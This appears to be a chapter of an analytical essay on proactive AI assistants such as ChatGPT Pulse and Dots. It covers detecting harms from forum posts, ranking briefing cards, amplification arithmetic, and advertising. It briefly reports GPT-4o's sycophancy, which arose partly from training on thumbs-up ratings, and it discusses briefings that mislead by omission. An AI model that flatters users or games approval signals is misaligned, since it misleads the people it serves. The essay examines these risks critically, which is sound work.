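Checking the data every day would normally produce a false alarm eventually, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real change. PuLSE uses a statistical test that accounts for this, which Dai and colleagues set to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 10% however long monitoring continues. The earliest alert about therapy would have come on October 29, 2024, more than five months after GPT-4o's release and six months before the sycophancy rollback. OpenAI already had some awareness of the issue, having published a short discussion of emotional reliance in August 2024.

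The early date depends partly on hindsight, because Dai and colleagues chose to track therapy when they already knew it would become important. Someone monitoring in 2024 would also have received an alert about gratitude toward ChatGPT at around the same time, and might not have known which alert to investigate. With the topics it had learned by March 2023, the software would not have produced an alert about therapy at all, because it represented that topic too poorly.

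An alert also isn't evidence of harm. About 20% of posts about therapy but not companionship also described ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People post about what seems new or upsetting, so a subject can fade from the forum as it becomes routine. Posts about programming declined, for example, probably in part because using ChatGPT for code had become ordinary.

Reddit's users aren't typical either, as they skew young, male, white and educated. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people on the forum discuss flattery, reports that the forum has 2.3 million weekly visitors, equal to about a third of one percent of the number who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025. Still, complaints on the forum revealed a concern that wasn't apparent from usage figures. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o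 with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about the change (about 30%) involved emotional attachment or support, a subject that accounts for 1.9% of messages.

This kind of monitoring depends on users noticing something worth posting about. The distrustful man who feels that his assistant finally understands him may post about that, but he is unlikely to report that he has become harder to live with. The woman who puts off her vaccination has even less to post about, since the answer she got and the decision she made were both reasonable.

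Her case might show up if the company released each new version in some regions before others and published the dates. A health service could then compare missed vaccinations among people with asthma in the early and late regions, without reading anyone's conversations. But most of them would not have asked the assistant. If one in ten did, the average effect would shrink from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, and the number of people needed in each set of regions would rise a hundredfold, to about 5.8 million.

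## Assistants that start the exchange

In the asthma example, only one person in ten had asked the assistant about the vaccine. The assistant could not mislead the other nine, because it never wrote to them. This is true only while an assistant waits for a question. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a daily briefing that let ChatGPT "start the conversation". It described the need to ask as a shortcoming, since people can ask only for things they already know about. If assistants increasingly write first, pull delivery, in which people get only what they ask for, may describe only the early versions.

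### Four choices

Push and pull are the ends of a range. Delivering information to someone involves four choices: when it arrives, what topic it covers, which words or pictures it contains, and when it stops. Products differ in who makes each choice.

| Delivery | Moment | Topic | Content | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | User | User | Model | User, by not asking again |
| Suggested follow-up | User, by accepting | Service proposes, user accepts | Model | User, though each answer can bring another suggestion |
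| Scheduled task | User, in advance | User, unless she leaves it open | Model | User, by pausing the task or setting an end condition |
| Daily briefing | Service, once a day | Service, guided by the user | Model | Service, after a fixed set |
| Always-on agent | Often the service | Often the service, within the user's goals and connected apps | Model | User, by changing its rules or turning it off |
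| Feed | User opens the app | Platform | Other people, mostly | User, because the posts keep coming |

The model supplies the content in every row except the last. Users of assistants have never controlled the content, so the change is in the other three columns.

Users largely decide when they see a social media feed. The brother saw his first fever video because he had opened the app on the bus. Social media apps also send notifications, but users see the feed itself only when they open the app. By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature, introduced in October 2026 for some American subscribers, that lets OpenAI's Dots assistants text their users with updates that may be relevant. These texts are more intrusive than a feed because users don't choose when they arrive.

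An assistant can also go further than suggesting follow-up questions and draft the user's next message. The same notes describe a test feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that does this by default. The user can accept the draft with a keypress and edit it, but still has to send it. This is convenient for code. If a company offered it to the sister while she was reading about asthma, the model could write both her question and the answer, and the conversation log would show the question as her request.

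### Pulse and its replacement

With Pulse, ChatGPT went through the user's stored memories, past chats and feedback overnight, researched subjects it expected to be useful, and presented the results in the morning as illustrated cards. Users could also connect their Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, a help page, lists the sources used to choose topics: memories, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps, and news and trends, including subjects adjacent to ones the user had already explored.

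A passing remark in a chat could be enough for ChatGPT Pulse to raise a topic later. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the launch post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested that users mention in an ordinary chat that they would like to visit Bora Bora someday. In *ChatGPT Pulse*, Manton (2025), who created the blogging service Micro.blog, describes getting useful cards about video formats, image descriptions and places to see in Oregon, although he had connected neither his email nor his calendar. ChatGPT had worked out from his questions that he ran Micro.blog, and he had told it about a trip.

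OpenAI offered Pulse first to subscribers on Pro, its expensive plan, and hoped to extend it to everyone. Pulse was still limited to Pro when OpenAI announced that it would retire the feature within 14 days and move daily updates into scheduled tasks. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) dates the new scheduled tasks to June 17, 2026, so if the notice appeared at the same time, Pulse ended around July 1. OpenAI said it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personalized, lead to some action and let the user steer.

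ChatGPT users can schedule a task by writing an instruction and setting a time, such as asking for a list of free local events every Friday. They can also ask ChatGPT to watch for a change and notify them when it happens. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan can have three active tasks and run each at most once a day. Plus subscribers can have five and Pro subscribers fifteen, and both can run them as often as every hour.

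For most tasks, this is a return to pull delivery, since a daily report on a topic the user named differs from a plain answer mainly in its timing. However, OpenAI advised people who missed Pulse to ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions they might find useful, based on their past chats and emails. Someone who does this chooses the time but lets the service choose the topic. OpenAI also creates at least one task itself. People who connect a bank account to ChatGPT may start getting a weekly update on their finances that they never set up, though they can pause or delete it.

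### What Dots do between requests

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working between conversations on a computer in the cloud. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets rules for what it may do on its own. At first OpenAI limited Dots mostly to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans and left out Pro users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. On December 2 it added those countries and the cheaper Plus plan, and made Dots the default for large companies on its Enterprise plan.

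OpenAI says a dot might, for example, notice an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal without being asked. It might also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. If the store matches prices, the dot can start a refund request once the user approves.

OpenAI calls the work that the dot does without being asked "proactive research." Search Engine Journal quoted the limits on this work from OpenAI's help pages at the launch. The dot can read connected sources that the user has permitted and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly message other people, change anything through a connected app, or control a browser or computer. Users can't relax these limits with their own rules. Anything the dot then does with its findings goes through OpenAI's ordinary safety checks, and the user has to approve every purchase.

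These limits mainly guard against unwanted actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person. They do less to prevent the kind of aggregate harm that feeds cause, which comes from choosing what to tell people. A system that can only read, take notes and report to its user can still report one thing and leave out another.

Users also have a limited view of a dot's memory. At launch they could not view or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an app stopped the dot from reading anything new there but didn't erase what it had already saved. The only way to delete its memories was to reset the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. In December OpenAI added a view of what each dot is working on and watching, and a privacy center for managing its access to information. The December announcement does not mention a way to read or edit individual memories. A user may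 therefore be able to see that her dot is watching apartment listings, but not that it has saved a note that she worries about vaccines.

Most ChatGPT users don't have a dot. iAfrica reports more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users, and not every paid plan includes Dots. Users without one still generally get content from ChatGPT only when they ask for it, apart from suggested questions and any tasks they schedule.

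In 2025 Google also released Magic Cue, a Pixel phone feature that shows relevant details from a user's messages and email without a request, and began testing CC, an agent that emails people a summary of the day ahead. Meta said the same year that it was testing chatbots that message people first to follow up on earlier conversations. It said a chatbot could do this only if the person had recently sent it at least five messages, and had to stop if the person didn't reply. Meta also launched Vibes, a feed of videos that are generated by AI, as an assistant's answers are.

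### Why ranking comes back

When a user asks an assistant about a vaccine, her question sets the topic. The assistant may still rank web pages before it answers, but it doesn't have to choose between the vaccine and her internet bill. An assistant that starts the exchange has to make that kind of choice. After a night of reading her chats, her calendar and the news, it might have 200 things it could tell her and room for six, so the 200 have to be ranked.

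Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it does this. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company would not disclose how much weight a dot gives to individual signals. A language model might instead choose by reasoning in words, without calculating a score. Either way, the result is an order of priority, and the simple score below uses invented numbers to show how such an order can go wrong.

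score = 0.5 × match with past chats + 0.3 × chance of a thumbs-up + 0.2 × prominence in the news

A week before the sister's appointment, there are two candidate cards. One summarizes a news report about a few people with asthma who reacted badly to the vaccine, with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The other explains how the clinic looks after patients with asthma on the day of the appointment, with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

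score of the news report = 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.79

score of the clinic card = 0.45 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.60

The news report ranks above the clinic card mostly because it is news. Both cards match her interests equally well, and the clinic card would probably do her more good. The thumbs-up term carries a known risk, since training on the same kind of rating helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic.

A feed can simply keep going down its list. An assistant that interrupts people also needs a rule for when to keep quiet. Suppose that a message has a probability p of being useful, that a useful message is worth b to the user, and that a useless one costs her c in lost attention. Sending it is worthwhile on average when

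p × b > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If a useful message saves ten minutes and a useless one wastes one minute, the rule is to send any message with more than a 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, chance of being useful. An assistant that followed this rule could send ten messages, each with a 10% chance of being useful, and waste the user's time with nine of them. The rule applies to each message separately, but the tenth interruption of the day is probably more disruptive than the first, so messages that each pass the rule can together leave the user worse off. The rule also depends on what the company counts as useful. If it counts replies, alarming messages will tend to look useful, because people reply to them.

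### One story and ten million users

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and that day's news includes the report about asthma and the vaccine. If the assistant only answers questions and 2% of users ask about the story, 200,000 people read an answer. If a morning briefing includes the story for 40% of users, the story reaches 4 million people.

A briefing has an obvious baseline for amplification, which an ordinary answer lacks: the same assistant without the briefing. A company could measure it with a holdout group. Here the ratio is

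4,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 20

If one reader in 200 then puts off a vaccination, as in the earlier example, the number of delays rises from 1,000 to 20,000. The real increase would probably be smaller. Many people would skip the card, and if only a quarter read it, the total falls to 5,000. People who ask about a scare may also be more worried to begin with, and so more likely to act on the answer, than people who see the card without asking.

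The same arithmetic applies to useful news. If the manufacturer recalls a batch of the vaccine, a briefing can tell 4 million people about it, while an assistant that waits to be asked tells 200,000. The woman who missed the December deadline for a heating grant would have benefited from a briefing about it.

A briefing also changes when people read. People ask questions throughout the day, but a briefing prepared overnight reaches everyone within a few hours. This could determine whether a harm with a threshold occurs. Suppose this time that few of the bank's million customers have heard the rumor, and that the bank still closes if more than 50,000 withdraw their money in a day. If 2% ask about the rumor and 15% of those who read an answer withdraw, the bank loses 3,000 customers. If a briefing mentions the rumor to 40% and the same share of readers withdraw, the bank loses 60,000 customers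 and closes. This could happen even if the briefing used the same text as the answers and carefully called the rumor unconfirmed.

Much of what OpenAI promises for Dots concerns private matters such as bills and refunds, where there is no shared story to spread. Dots can still have a combined effect, because many of them will notice the same opportunity. Suppose a chain sells 100,000 televisions and then cuts the price by $300. If 3% of the buyers notice and ask for the difference, the chain pays out $900,000. If assistants prompt 60% of them to ask, it pays $18 million and may well abolish its price-match policy for everyone, including people without an assistant, even though each refund was fair. Apartment hunters could face a similar problem when several hundred of them get an alert about the same apartment.

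An assistant that can write first also has a better way to correct its mistakes. If a user reads a misleading answer, repairing the model helps her only if she asks again, but a service that sent out a misleading card could send a correction to the same people the next morning. Pulse's design made such errors harder for outsiders to check, because each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked about it. Someone who remembered a strange claim a week later might have had no record of it.

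### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI presented Pulse as useful, steerable and finite. It argued that Pulse was useful because people don't always know what to ask. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, who then oversaw OpenAI's consumer products and had earlier run the Facebook app, compared Pulse with the human assistants whom wealthy people employ to anticipate their needs. She noted that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. OpenAI also quoted a student who had been asking ChatGPT how to arrange his time off during a stay in Taiwan. Pulse suggested planning his breaks around the release dates of train tickets, which he said he would never have looked up.

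Users could steer ChatGPT Pulse by saying what they wanted to see the next day, rating the cards and deleting their past feedback. According to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse to proactively write you morning briefs*, Pulse stopped after a few reports and told the user that was all for the day. Fry, who led work on Pulse, said this was a deliberate choice to make it unlike social media apps built to maximize engagement.

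Critics compared ChatGPT Pulse to a feed. Intelligencer's *Sam Altman's Plan to Turn ChatGPT Into a Feed* argued that talk of tireless personal assistants made something ordinary look new, and that most people would see "a recommendation feed". Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll" but also a notable step toward tools that work for people in the background, and asked how often anyone would want a language model to contact them first. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Pulse is here* left readers to decide whether it was "chatbait". Edwards (2025), in *ChatGPT Pulse delivers morning updates based on your chat history*, described it as a "push" feature.

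The closing message distinguishes the briefing from a feed because it prevents a user from scrolling through fever videos until two in the morning. It does less about harm that builds up slowly. The brother's forty videos in two months come to fewer than one a day. A briefing of six cards a day would show him 360 cards over the same period without any scrolling, and if one in nine were like those videos, he would see as many as he did in the feed.

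Steering is also limited. A user can ask for less about vaccines or more about tennis, but she can't ask about topics she hasn't seen or thought of, and a briefing may mislead her mainly through what it leaves out. Leung and Urminsky's experiment with two chatbots suggested that people can't tell a narrow answer from a balanced one. If so, they are unlikely to notice a narrow selection of topics.

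OpenAI then dropped Pulse, the product with the clearest stopping point. Its announcements of Dots describe ways to see and delete a dot's tasks, but mention no equivalent of the message that ended each day's Pulse. This may be unavoidable, because an agent watching for a price drop can't sensibly stop at a set time each day. Without such a message, though, Fry's answer to the comparison with social media doesn't apply to Dots.

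How a company earns its money affects how much weight to give these design choices. Someone who pays a fixed subscription brings OpenAI no extra revenue by reading a seventh card, and the company has to pay for the computing power used to research it. A feed that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay. OpenAI promised not to keep people scrolling when the product was sold by subscription, and keeping that promise would cost it more revenue if the product carried ads.

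### How people respond to unprompted help

There is little public evidence on whether people want this kind of help. When OpenAI tested Pulse with college students, many began to find it useful only after they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. That fits the company's later decision to move daily updates into scheduled tasks. OpenAI also reported "strong engagement" with the tasks it had added to Pulse, which shows that people used them but not that they were better off. Neither finding came from a randomized comparison.

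An older precedent is Clippy, the animated paper clip that Microsoft added to Office in the 1990s to offer help with whatever the user seemed to be doing. So many people disliked it that Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001. Clippy guessed badly, so its failure is weak evidence about an assistant that guesses well.

People also care who seems to be behind a message. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that after staff connected ChatGPT to the company's internal messaging system, people really disliked it when a coworker's ChatGPT asked them for help, even with work they would gladly have done if the coworker had asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression, and it concerns assistants that ask for help, whereas a briefing offers it. But OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses and bring them into meetings, so more people will hear from assistants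 that belong to somebody else.

Some trials of ordinary assistants resemble push delivery more than they seem to. Hewitt and colleagues assigned each participant a policy topic, and Leung and Urminsky told people what to search for, so participants, like readers of a briefing, got information on a subject somebody else had picked. The effect sizes in those studies are therefore some guide to how a briefing might affect an attentive reader, though a card glanced at for five seconds would presumably have less effect.

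A direct test would vary two things at random: whether people get a daily briefing, and whether they or the service choose its topics. Researchers would then measure what people know and worry about after a few months, as well as whether they liked the briefing. They should also look at what people ask. Suppose 5% of the users who got a service-chosen briefing later ask the assistant about vaccine reactions, compared with 3% of those who got no briefing. Then

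(5 − 3) ÷ 5 = 40%

of the questions about reactions in the briefing group exist because of the briefing. An audit that simply counted requests would treat all of them as the users' own idea.

### Virality, creators and advertisers

Some of what made feeds harmful is still absent when an assistant starts the exchange. As with private answers, nobody competes for likes in a morning briefing or sees how others reacted to it, and one user's thumbs-up doesn't send a card to her neighbors.

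Viral topics can still enter an assistant's briefings from outside. Pulse's signals included news and trends, and a subject often becomes a trend because people are sharing it on social media. If enough people post fever videos, newspapers may write about them, and a briefing may then report the story to people who have never used TikTok. The briefing would probably be calmer and better sourced than the videos.

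Scheduled tasks can also spread from person to person. ChatGPT lets a user share a task through a link, and anyone who opens it can read the instructions and create their own copy, which includes the instructions and schedule but not the creator's chats or memories. Sharing is harmless for most tasks, such as a vocabulary drill, but a campaign group could circulate one that prompts ChatGPT every morning for the latest injuries linked to vaccines. Each follower who copied it would send a loaded question every day without typing it.

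Publishers and sellers can compete for a place in a briefing, as they already can for a place in an answer. Manton was hopeful because he thought a briefing would add chances to point readers to other websites, whereas an ordinary answer often replaces a search. Publishers have reason to be less hopeful, since AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* describes major falls in traffic as people turn to AI to search. An OpenAI executive replied that ChatGPT's factual answers link to their sources, and that conversations can show publishers how people engage with their work. But if a card gives the whole story, few readers may have a reason to follow the link, even if many people see the card.

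Advertisers are adapting to ChatGPT in general faster than to its proactive features. OpenAI already shows ads beneath answers on its free and Go plans. In September 2026 it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with the business's own agent, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* reports that the furniture seller Wayfair joined the trial, and quotes a media buyer who says ChatGPT ads mostly haven't delivered returns. AdExchanger puts ChatGPT's ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, against a goal of $100 billion by 2030. That goal gives OpenAI a strong reason to look for new places to put ads.

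OpenAI told Digiday that it doesn't use information from a person's dot to target ads. It said it wants to get the unsponsored version right before considering how ads might appear in it, but did not rule them out. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at the research firm Sonata Insights, expects ads aimed at AI agents to start appearing from 2027. Brands would then try to get onto the list of things an assistant considers mentioning, instead of bidding to appear beside a search, and the user would see only the recommendation. Feed users can at least see which posts are sponsored, so Williamson wants OpenAI to disclose the incentives behind any ad it shows to an agent.
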